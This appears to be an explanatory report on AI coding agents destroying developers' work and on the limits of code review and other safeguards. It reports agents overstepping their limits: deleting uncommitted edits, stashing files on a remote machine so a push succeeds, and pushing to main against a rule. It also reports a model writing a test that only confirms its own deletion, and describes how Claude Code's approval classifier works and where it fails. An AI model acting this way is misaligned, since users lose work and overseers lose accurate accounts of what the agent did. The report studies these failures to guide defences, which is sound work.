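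A lower rate per task doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. A company that switches from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra and then doubles its number of runs would expect 12.6 severity-3 events a month, almost as many as before.

### What lists of accidents cannot show

Unlike the simulations, public reports of accidents describe real losses, but nobody knows how many sessions ended without one. In July 2026, Shumer, Lemos and a few others reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files or databases. Ten such reports would mean one accident in 10,000 sessions if people had run 100,000 sessions, and one in ten million if they had run 100 million.

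The number of reports also depends on more than the number of accidents. A popular new model gets more use, and people are more likely to post about a deletion after another one has made the news. Someone whose agent throws away a finished rebase may never notice, and a company that loses a customer's data has good reasons to keep quiet. A cluster of reports after a release is a good reason to investigate, as OpenAI did, but it doesn't establish that the new model is worse. In this case, the simulation had already suggested that it was worse before the deletions made the news.

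Missing totals also make it harder to draw conclusions from what the accidents have in common. Vaughan emphasizes that all the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. But if nine out of ten users worked in that mode and the sandbox made no difference, a set of ten reports would still come entirely from full-access users about a third of the time. The better argument for a sandbox doesn't depend on how many people use one: it blocks writes outside the project folder, so it would have prevented the deletion of a home directory.

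## Why does the diff not show the damage?

A diff lists only the lines that differ between two commits, so it can't show the loss of work that was never committed. Other work disappears without showing up as a deleted line. Some damage is hard to find among unrelated changes, or happens in code that the diff doesn't include.

### Work that was never in a commit

In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, a 2026 bug report, a Cursor user describes a folder with about 20 changed files. The user asked the agent to open a pull request with only the user interface changes. The agent chose the right changes but deleted the others, which the user estimated were three quarters of the session's progress.

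A reviewer of that pull request would have seen exactly the change the user had asked for, because the deleted edits were in neither of the commits that GitHub compares. The code was correct, so even a perfect reviewer would have approved it.

Cursor replied that the request was reasonable and that the agent should have made a backup branch or stashed the other edits. Stashing saves uncommitted changes separately on the user's machine and returns the files to their last committed state. Cursor also suggested looking for the lost work in places such as the reflog, the stash list and the editor's file history, but the user had already moved on to another solution.

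Several everyday Git commands can delete work in this way. Wizard Zines warns in a comic that `git clean` deletes untracked files and that checking out a file from another branch overwrites any uncommitted edits to it. The newer `git restore` command can also overwrite uncommitted edits. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, Cursor confirms that its agent removed a user's uncommitted changes with that command and calls this a known issue.

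Stashing is safer than deleting, but it can still do damage that no pull request shows. *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands* describes an agent that has to push a project to another computer, which refuses the push because its copy has uncommitted changes. The agent logs in to that computer and stashes everything there, including untracked files, so that the push succeeds. Git still has the files, but they are no longer in the project folder, so any program that reads its passwords from one of them will stop working. A stash isn't part of any branch under review, so the reviewer sees only the commits the agent pushed.

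A diff doesn't show changes to the data in a database. The agent that emptied a website's database through Prisma could have done so without changing a line of code.

The agent's session log sometimes contains work that Git didn't record. When his computer crashed, Willison (2026) lost a feature that existed only in a temporary folder, and Claude Code rebuilt it from its logs. This works only for text the agent wrote or read. If a programmer typed an hour of edits and the agent deleted them without opening the file, the log will contain the command but not the edits.

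### Losses that leave no deleted lines

GitHub shows deleted lines in red, but work lost on a feature branch often doesn't appear in red.

In the invented case where an agent's forced push replaced a colleague's commit C on the branch `search`, suppose the branch has an open pull request into `main` and C added 30 lines. GitHub compares the branch with the merge base, the last commit it shares with `main`. Before the forced push, the diff showed the 30 lines in green. Afterwards, it doesn't show them at all, because GitHub marks lines red only if the merge base has them and the branch lacks them, and the merge base never had these. Someone who opens the pull request for the first time sees a change that looks complete. If C included tests for its 30 lines, the forced push removed those too, so the remaining tests can all pass.

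The discarded rebase is even harder to see. After the agent's push, the merge base is still the old starting point, so the pull request shows the developer's old commits D and E as it did the day before, plus the agent's test in F. The developer had resolved a conflict with `main` in the rebased commits but never pushed them, so GitHub has no copy that could reveal the loss.

| On the pull request page | After the forced push | After the discarded rebase |
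|---|---|---|
| Changed files | The 30 lines are missing, with nothing in red | Same as the day before, plus the new test |
| List of commits | B' in place of B and C | D and E, plus F |
| Timeline | An entry for a forced push | An entry for an ordinary new commit |
| Merge status | No new warning | Conflict with `main`, as before the rebase |

The forced push leaves a link in the pull request's timeline. The link opens a two-dot comparison, directly between the branch's old latest commit and the new one, which shows the 30 deleted lines in red. A branch without a pull request has no timeline, so a reader has to look for the forced push in GitHub's Activity View.

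A forced push to `main` can also leave a clue in someone else's pull request. Suppose a third programmer started a branch from the colleague's commit before the agent removed that commit from `main`. That programmer's pull request will now show the colleague's lines in green, as if they were new, and merging it would restore them.

Researchers who study rewritten histories also need an earlier record. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) counts a commit as altered when an older snapshot of a repository contains it and a later one doesn't. In *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, Mockus (2026) uses a public log of GitHub activity and infers a forced push when a push starts from a different commit than the one where the previous push ended. By this method, about a quarter of 78 million repositories have had at least one forced push. The count is rough because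 a missing log entry can look like a forced push, and it includes harmless tidying as well as lost work. Neither study could have found the missing commits by reading only the current branch, as most reviewers do.

### Damage mixed with other people's changes

The timeline link works well as long as the old and new versions of the branch start from the same commit on `main`. During a long review they often don't. A reviewer asks for a correction, and the author makes it, rebases the branch to bring it up to date and force-pushes the result:

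```
 ----M1---------M2      main
      \          \
       P          P'    pull request before and after the rebase
```

The link compares P with P', so the result contains both the author's correction and everything that `main` gained between M1 and M2. The tab with the changed files leaves out those changes to `main` because it compares P' with M2. But it shows the whole pull request, so a reviewer who has already read it has to read it again to find the correction. In a GitHub discussion, *Improve workflow when force-pushing during code reviews*, a user complains that reviewers often find it very hard or impossible to identify what such a push changed.

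In *Recovering Revisions of Pull Requests with Altered History*, Sun, Randrianaina and colleagues (2026) found forced pushes in 26% of the 935,011 pull requests they collected from 1,445 well-maintained projects. Forced pushes are so common that a reviewer has little reason to be alarmed by one in the timeline.

Of the 568,218 forced pushes, 37.1% mixed the pull request's changes with updates from `main`, and 41.4% did not. The researchers couldn't classify the rest, almost always because somebody had since deleted the commits or the branch. In 45.9% of the mixed cases, the pull request's own changes were the same before and after the push, so every difference between the two versions came from `main`. A reviewer comparing them could read hundreds of lines without finding anything new from the author.

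The researchers built a tool called AntiDiffamine to separate the two kinds of change. It finds the commits on `main` where the old and new versions start, here M1 and M2. If they are the same commit, a direct comparison is enough. Otherwise, the tool replays the old version on top of M2 and compares the result with P'. Both sides then contain the same updates from `main`, so the comparison shows only the author's changes.

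The replay worked on the first attempt in 76.2% of the mixed cases, and the median comparison in those cases shrank from 31 changed files to none. When the replay hit a conflict, the tool retried with the new version's text for the conflicting lines, which brought the total to 98.1%. The retry could hide a loss within those lines because it makes both sides the same there. The tool flags the conflicts separately, so a reviewer can check what the author kept.

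The researchers then looked at Kubernetes, a large open-source system for running software across many machines. They found 523 pairs of pull request versions in which the earlier version failed a required automated check and the later one passed. In 130 pairs, a direct comparison of the two versions also included changes from the main branch. Two people examined 124 of these pairs to identify the files in the pull request that had fixed the failure. On average, 2% of the files in the direct comparison were part of the fix, compared with 54% with AntiDiffamine. Some of that gain comes from pairs in which an update from the main branch had fixed the failure, so the correct list of files was empty.

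AntiDiffamine could help with the overwritten commit. If the agent had rebased `search` before forcing its push, the colleague's 30 lines would be mixed in with the updates from `main`, and the tool would filter out those updates and leave only the 30 lines in red. It would not help with the discarded rebase, because it looks for forced pushes and the agent made an ordinary one. The study measures the clutter in mixed comparisons, but not how often it causes reviewers to miss damage. Sun and colleagues leave finding out what programmers think of the tool to future work.

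### Visible edits that break something elsewhere

If an agent deletes a function, the diff shows the function in red. It doesn't show an unchanged file that still calls the function, so a reviewer has to know about that file or search for it.

*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that mainly require deleting code. The researchers restored old code that developers had removed from 34 open-source Python projects, and kept 200 cases in which it made previously passing tests fail. The agent had to find the old code and remove it without damaging the current version. The correct solution deleted an average of 257 lines from about 16 files. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23% of the tasks completely.

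In 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed before the agent started, so the researchers could check whether it broke anything that had worked. Every model broke something in at least one task, and this happened in 115 of 791 runs, or about 15%. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also repaired a test file that had been failing. A reviewer could confirm that one of those changes fixed a real problem and approve it without noticing what it broke.

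In a project called explainshell, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test to check the deletion. The test checked only that the method was absent, so it passed. One of the project's existing tests called the method and failed. In the diff, a reviewer would have seen a deleted method, as expected in a clean-up, next to a passing test that seemed to confirm that the deletion was correct.

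The setup may have raised the number of failures. The researchers hid the tests they used for grading, whereas an agent in an ordinary project could have run them and noticed the problem. They also stopped each run after an hour, while some agents were still working, and graded the edits made by then.

A diff can also leave out necessary changes even when every line in it is correct. In a small test published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, an engineer gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of nine real Kubernetes bugs and compared its fixes with those of human contributors. Each run gave the agent one of three ways to search the code. For one bug, the contributors had passed an error on to the calling code and changed that code to tolerate it. With all three search methods, the agent instead suppressed the error where it arose and did not change the calling code. For another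 bug, it fixed the main fault every time but missed required changes in related files. A reviewer would have to know which files should be in the diff to notice this. The test is limited evidence, since each run had only five minutes and the model is no longer among the newest.

People break distant code too, and in some kinds of work they may do it more often. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) searched pull requests in Python projects for changes that could break other code, such as a renamed function or a removed parameter. Such changes appeared in 3.45% of the file changes made by agents and 7.40% of those made by people. In maintenance, agents had higher rates than people, at 6.72% against 4.36% for restructuring code and 9.35% against 4.95% for routine chores. These figures count possible breakage, because the researchers' program reads only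 the diff and, like a reviewer who does the same, can't tell whether anyone uses a renamed function.

### Damage that happens before anyone looks

Even a diff that shows all the damage doesn't help if nobody opens it in time. In *claude code ate my repo*, a developer describes running ten Claude Code sessions on one repository. All ten shared one Git index, the list of files for the next commit. Scripts around the agent added each edited file to the index and committed automatically when a session ended. One night the index became corrupted, probably because two sessions used it at once, and Git created a new one containing a single file.

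Git treats a tracked file that is missing from the index as deleted, so the next automatic commit deleted 876 files, by the developer's count. A model then wrote the commit message "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files" from the diff. The message described the changes fairly well but made an accident sound like planned cleanup.

The diff showed all the deletions, and a glance at it would have revealed the problem. But the commit didn't need anyone's approval, so nothing prompted the developer to look. The developer found out by chance, when the code editor listed hundreds of files as untracked. The developer then restored them from the previous commit.

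That delay did little harm because nothing had acted on the commit in the meantime. In the Karakun accident, a similar commit started a production deployment as soon as the agent pushed it, and a command that deletes a database takes effect without a push. A person who reads the diff the next morning can discover such damage and perhaps repair it, but can't prevent it.

### What changes if the agent can only propose

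A good objection is that the fault may lie with teams that let agents skip review, not with review itself. Review can block a change only if it must happen before the change takes effect. A team can require this by making a pull request the agent's only way to alter `main` or start a deployment, and by setting GitHub to refuse the merge until a person has approved the change and the automated tests have passed.

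A gate like this would probably have stopped the largest deletions of code. The Karakun agent would have had to propose emptying two repositories, and the automatic commit would have become a proposal to remove 876 files. GitHub may not display a diff that is too large, but the number of deleted files would still have been a warning. If a reviewer had approved one of these proposals without reading it, a failed test or build could have blocked it. However, GitHub by default lets a repository's administrators merge a pull request that doesn't meet the requirements, so an agent using an administrator's login could bypass the gate.

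The reply is also strong for visible edits that break code elsewhere, provided the project has good tests. In *RepoClean*, the projects' own tests detected all 115 regressions, so a gate that ran them would have caught every one. But Yuan and colleagues could count only damage that the tests detect, so we don't know how much other damage would get through. Many projects also have fewer tests than the popular ones in the benchmark.

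Mixed comparisons remain a problem because they arise while a reviewer is deciding whether to approve the pull request. They are the easiest of the four to fix, since the reviewer can reread the whole pull request or use a tool such as AntiDiffamine.

The gate on `main` doesn't prevent losses on feature branches, which can happen without any deleted lines in the diff. An agent has to push to another branch before it can open a pull request. If a colleague is also working on that branch, the agent can overwrite the colleague's commit, and the pull request may still pass every check. Giving each agent its own branch would prevent this, but it wouldn't save the developer's discarded rebase, which existed only on the developer's machine. In that case, the gate would still block the old version from merging until somebody resolved the conflict with `main` again, so the developer would lose the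 work but the shared code would be safe.

The review gate does not protect work that was never in a commit. The Cursor user's agent proposed a correct change and left the decision to a person, as a gate requires, but the other edits were already gone. In the accidents involving the deleted home directories, the PocketOS volume and the emptied databases, which were among the most damaging, a team could have reviewed every line of code the agents wrote and still lost the data.

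## Does review get weaker as agents produce more?

When agents write more code, reviewers have less time for each change and may miss mistakes they would otherwise have caught. More reviewers would help catch those mistakes, but not damage that never appears in the diff, such as the loss of uncommitted edits.

Nearly all the research is about the shortage of reviewers' attention. At one company that measured this closely, people now comment on a much smaller share of changes. The evidence that the code has become worse is weaker, and the usual measures of bad code would not detect lost commits or data.

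### Twice as many pull requests for each reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

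The estimated effect of AI is the change in each developer's output after that person started using Cursor or Claude Code, minus the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes influences that affected everyone, such as the officer's email. It can't fully rule out that the keenest developers changed their working habits at the same time as they took up the tools.

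The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the researchers' main estimate, AI use accounts for only part of that increase, raising output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Whatever the cause, the company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

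Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a week for 20 pull requests, or 15 minutes each. At 2.09 times the volume, that falls to about 7 minutes. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line falls from about 26 seconds to about 7. Nobody timed the reviewers, so the 300 minutes is an assumption, but the increases in volume and length are real.

Reviewers can protect their time for some changes by skipping others, and this company did. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the percentages hide what happened to the number of reviews. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the figures work out roughly as follows:

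| What people did | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they had not stopped reviewing. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while that reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The simplest explanation is that people had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved most of the extra changes quickly. Some of these approvals may still have followed a close reading, because a reviewer may have nothing to add to a good change, or an AI reviewer may have already pointed out the obvious problems.

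After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or closure than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% longer reading. The labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments.

The company had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, which made rapid growth easier. He et al. treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

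### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which is good evidence that review did not suddenly collapse. If overloaded reviewers had begun approving large amounts of broken code, developers would have had to revert more of it after the merge. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat.

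Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose faster. Developers can also repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the company's data doesn't show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

He et al. looked for signs that AI-authored changes needed more repairs. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging an AI-authored change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

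None of this would show the losses described earlier. A commit overwritten on a feature branch disappears before anybody has merged it, so there is nothing to revert. Restoring a production database from a backup is not a revert either, nor is resolving a conflict again after a discarded rebase, so all of these accidents could become ten times as common without changing the revert rate.

Incident counts might show more than the revert rate, because a team would probably record a deleted database as an incident. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) quotes figures from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. The summary also doesn't separate lost data from ordinary bugs, so these figures give a reason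 to distrust the revert rate but are a weak measure of destructive actions.

### How closely people read agents' changes

A common worry is that people wave agents' code through because it looks polished. The evidence for this is mixed.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. 61% had received no review, but many of these projects may review few pull requests from anyone. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of people's.

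Many of those reviews came from AI tools. Only 8% of the reviewed pull requests written by agents had human reviewers alone, compared with 25% of the reviewed ones written by people. The share in which a person took any part in the review was almost the same, about 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for people's.

About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on other people's pull requests. The researchers classed most of the remaining comments as human review, but this category includes messages as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The study therefore measures how often people commented but doesn't show how carefully they read the code. It also cites earlier research that found reviews of human code were often brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals, so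 close reading was not the norm before agents either.

Other findings suggest that people may be more wary of agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code was worse. At the company with the doubling target, AI-generated and human code went through about the same number of rounds.

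*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, but they described largely the same checks for both. These answers are self-reported, and a reviewer with 40 changes waiting may check less than they say. Even so, the results fit a shortage of time better than a general willingness to trust agents as an explanation for weaker review.

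Longer changes make the shortage worse. After the company announced its target, the median AI-authored pull request had 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. Some evidence suggests that large changes also contain more problems. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, Anthropic's automated reviewer reported findings in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Some difference is expected, because a larger change has more places for a mistake. The figures leave out problems the automated reviewer missed, and they don't show whether people read large changes less carefully.

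### Fixes that nobody merged

Reviewers also spend time on changes that are never merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examines 3,225 bug fixes written wholly or partly by Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude. Projects closed 1,497 of them (46.41%) without merging them. The pull requests predate 2026, so the rate may differ for current agents.

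At a rejection rate of 46.41%, reviewers who read every proposal in full would read nearly 1.9 proposals for each one merged. At 7.5 minutes per proposal, each merged fix would take 14 minutes of review, including 6.5 minutes spent on rejected proposals.

That figure is probably too high, judging by why the fixes were rejected. The researchers read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes and found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Another 53 fixes had closed automatically after a period of inactivity, perhaps unread. In 23 cases the agent had failed, for example by becoming unreachable, and in 21 the automated tests or build had failed. The researchers traced only 31 rejections to problems with the implementation, such as an incorrect fix or the wrong approach.

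Abujadallah and colleagues estimated review effort from the number of changed lines and comments, and did not measure reading time. The median rejected fix had between 1 and 4.5 comments, depending on the reason for rejection, compared with 2 for merged fixes. They conclude that almost half the comments were wasted. Some of that effort was useful, though, because review is meant to stop bad fixes. The waste should also be smaller at a company like the one with the doubling target, where 85% of pull requests still merged.

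Only one of the 306 fixes was rejected for breaking something that had worked. Perhaps agents rarely did this, or the automated tests caught it first and the researchers counted it as a test failure. Reviewers may also have missed it, since agents did sometimes break working code in the *RepoClean* tests.

### When models do the reviewing

Anthropic has responded to the shortage by having models do most of the reading. In March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced an automated reviewer and reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". According to Osmani, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool.

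In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang write that changes to Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Reading 30,000 changes a day at 7.5 minutes each would take nearly 470 people working eight hours a day. Claude Code has a separate repository, where Claude writes about 90% of the code.

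A change to Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the diff with a fresh prompt.
2. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real.
3. A separate automated review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
4. A classifier rates the risk of the change. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, low-risk changes such as documentation need no human approval, ordinary product changes need one, and the riskiest need two.
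5. The tests run again on the latest main branch before the merge. Anthropic's staff then usually try new features before other users get them.

The aim is for most pull requests to involve no more than one person, who may be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents. Willison, who quoted the post, had similarly argued in August that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change.

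From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. An exact doubling and a fall of exactly 40% would have meant 20% more reverts. These are the team's own figures, without a comparison group, and the models may have improved over the same months. The figures suggest that a team can read much less of each change without having to revert a larger share, at least if it has good tests and a quick way to undo mistakes.

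Automated reviewers also have trouble deciding what deserves attention. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) cites two examples from the post: a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

Critics point out that Claude is reviewing its own work. The blogger paddo searched personal logs for changes that Claude had passed and that a model from a different company or model family had then reviewed (*Claude Reviewing Claude*, 2026).

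The second model found a serious bug in 29 of the 51 cases. The logs come from only one developer. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the same bugs, so the result doesn't show that using a different model made the difference.

Osmani describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, but the result suggests that one automated reviewer misses much of what another would report.

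A different model doesn't help when neither model receives the evidence. In the invented example of the forced push to the `search` branch, a model that receives only the pull request's diff is no more likely than a human reviewer to notice that the colleague's 30 lines are gone.

Some automated reviewers receive more than the diff. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes agents that examine a change in the context of the full codebase. This should help with visible edits that break something elsewhere, since a model can search every unchanged file for calls to a deleted function much faster than a person can. The table compares this with giving a human reviewer more time:

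| Damage | More time for a human reviewer | A model that can search the current code |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong line in the diff | Helps | Helps |
| A deleted function that an unchanged file still calls | Helps if the reviewer searches for it | Helps |
| A colleague's commit overwritten on a feature branch | Helps only if the reviewer opens the forced push in the timeline | Does not help without the old version |
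| Deleted uncommitted edits or database records | Does not help | Does not help |

The fresh prompt in the Claude Code team's first step has a similar limit. The second agent doesn't inherit the first agent's mistaken assumptions, so it is more likely to notice a bug. But if it receives only the diff and the code, it can't see the commands the first agent ran, which might include a `git restore` or a forced push. A reviewer that also read the session log could spot such a command and warn the user while the lost commit was still in somebody's reflog. The warning would come too late to save uncommitted edits or a database without a backup.

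## Which safeguards stop these mistakes?

Unlike review, most other safeguards act before the damage happens. Developers can train the model to be careful, and users can give it rules. The harness can check a command before running it, and the computer or server can block it. If these fail, the user depends on backups and whatever Git has kept. Limits outside the agent can work even when the agent hasn't detected a problem, as in many of the accidents described so far.

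### Training a model to leave other people's edits alone

OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.3-Codex less likely to overwrite the user's edits through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During training, a second model played a user whose edits conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program for the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

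The new model kept the user's changes more often than its predecessor, but the training and the instructions were introduced together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

This training is suited to preventing accidents like Cursor's agent removing a user's uncommitted changes with `git restore`. It is less likely to protect the colleague's commit C in the invented case, because that commit was on the server and the agent never saw it. OpenAI doesn't describe any practice tasks in which a colleague pushes to the same branch.

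Training a model to avoid destructive actions takes none of the user's time, but developers also have to reward finishing the task, or the model may learn to avoid editing anything.

### Rules in the prompt

The makers of coding agents also include cautions in the agents' standing instructions. *Executing actions with care*, an unofficial copy of a passage from Claude Code's instructions, lets the model edit files and run tests freely but directs it to check with the user before doing anything that is hard to reverse or that affects shared systems, because losing work can do far more harm than a short pause.

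*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes similar instructions in OpenDev, an open-source agent. They cover risky actions, using Git, and reading a file before editing it. Instructions lose influence as a session gets longer, so OpenDev also inserts reminders when they apply.

Such instructions can restrain an agent that correctly predicts what its command will do. They do little when the agent wrongly assumes that `$HOME` points to a scratch folder, because they allow local actions such as deleting a scratch folder. The Prisma command that emptied a live database looked like a comparison, so an agent could have followed the instructions exactly and still run it.

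Agents also break rules that clearly apply. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed an instruction. Some agents ignored an instruction that was still in the prompt, and others no longer had it because the harness had shortened a long session.

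The Karakun developer tested how reliably an agent follows a rule under pressure. With no Git rules, the agent pushed a routine change straight to `main`. With a rule that changes to `main` must go through a pull request, it created a branch instead. The developer then staged an emergency in which a bad commit had broken production, the team couldn't work, and the agent had to fix the problem immediately. In 2 of 7 runs, the agent pushed to `main` despite the rule.

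Both pushes were correct reverts that the agent had verified, so neither did any harm. But the accident that emptied two branches also began with an agent reverting a bad commit on `main`, so the agent broke the rule in the kind of situation it was meant for. With only seven runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

Rules are easy to write, but each one takes up space in every prompt. The developer dropped two rules that described the original mistakes after the agent avoided those mistakes in five replays without being told to. One remaining rule requires the agent to read the list of changed files before each commit and account for every file, so an agent that followed it would have noticed 723 deletions.

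### Asking the user before each command

An approval prompt shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. An attentive user would have a good chance of catching `rm -rf "$HOME"` before it deleted the home directory. The prompt would offer less protection against `prisma migrate diff`, or against `git revert` in a shallow clone, because both look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the details.

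People also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. A high approval rate is expected because most commands are safe, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look at those more closely.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, which lets the agent run commands without asking the user. With the checks on, an agent that runs 300 commands could interrupt its user 300 times, leaving little time for anything else. Experience doesn't seem to make people more cautious. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

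Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 reports, the user had auto-approved the agent's actions. In 31 reports, which may overlap with the 80, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. For instance, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

Anthropic measured how much attention people pay to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Given the same commands, the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

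Anthropic published these figures while making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Those lower stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the projects were unfamiliar throughout. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so people would probably do even worse with a command that is dangerous because of the state of the repository.

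### Letting a model approve the commands

In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether to approve actions that need a check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review those edits in Git. That reasoning fails if an edit overwrites something the user hadn't committed. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project go to the classifier, unless the user has already allowed them through a narrow rule.

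The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass rechecks only the flagged actions, which reduces that rate to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

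Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and the classifier let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, including earlier ones. It doesn't receive the output of those commands, because hostile text in a file or web page could influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. The classifier can therefore follow a sequence of commands, but it can't check what state they have produced.

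This matters in accidents like Karakun's, which happened in auto mode. The classifier's input included a revert, a commit and a push, but not Git's list of the files about to disappear. Anthropic's default rules also tell the classifier to block direct pushes to `main`, and the developer's account doesn't explain why these went through. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned that the classifier may allow a risky action when it lacks information about the user's environment.

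Anthropic has since given the classifier some of that information. The classifier now receives the repository's current Git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, which should help it protect uncommitted edits. The status might not have saved the finished rebase in the invented case, where Git's status message misled the agent.

Anthropic examined real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

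The wording of a classifier's rules also matters. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) found that rules with explicit examples generally caught more hazards and interrupted harmless work less. Beno's company sells the kind of check that was tested.

Better wording can't reveal what a command will do in a particular folder. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out old build files and rebuilds a project. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes, so the same command removes only the build folder in one project but the source code and Git history in another.

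The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to keep its changes. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment, with the network turned off. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command, and holds back the output. It lists the files that changed, any attempts to use the network, and any reads of passwords or keys, and sends this list to an approving model along with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

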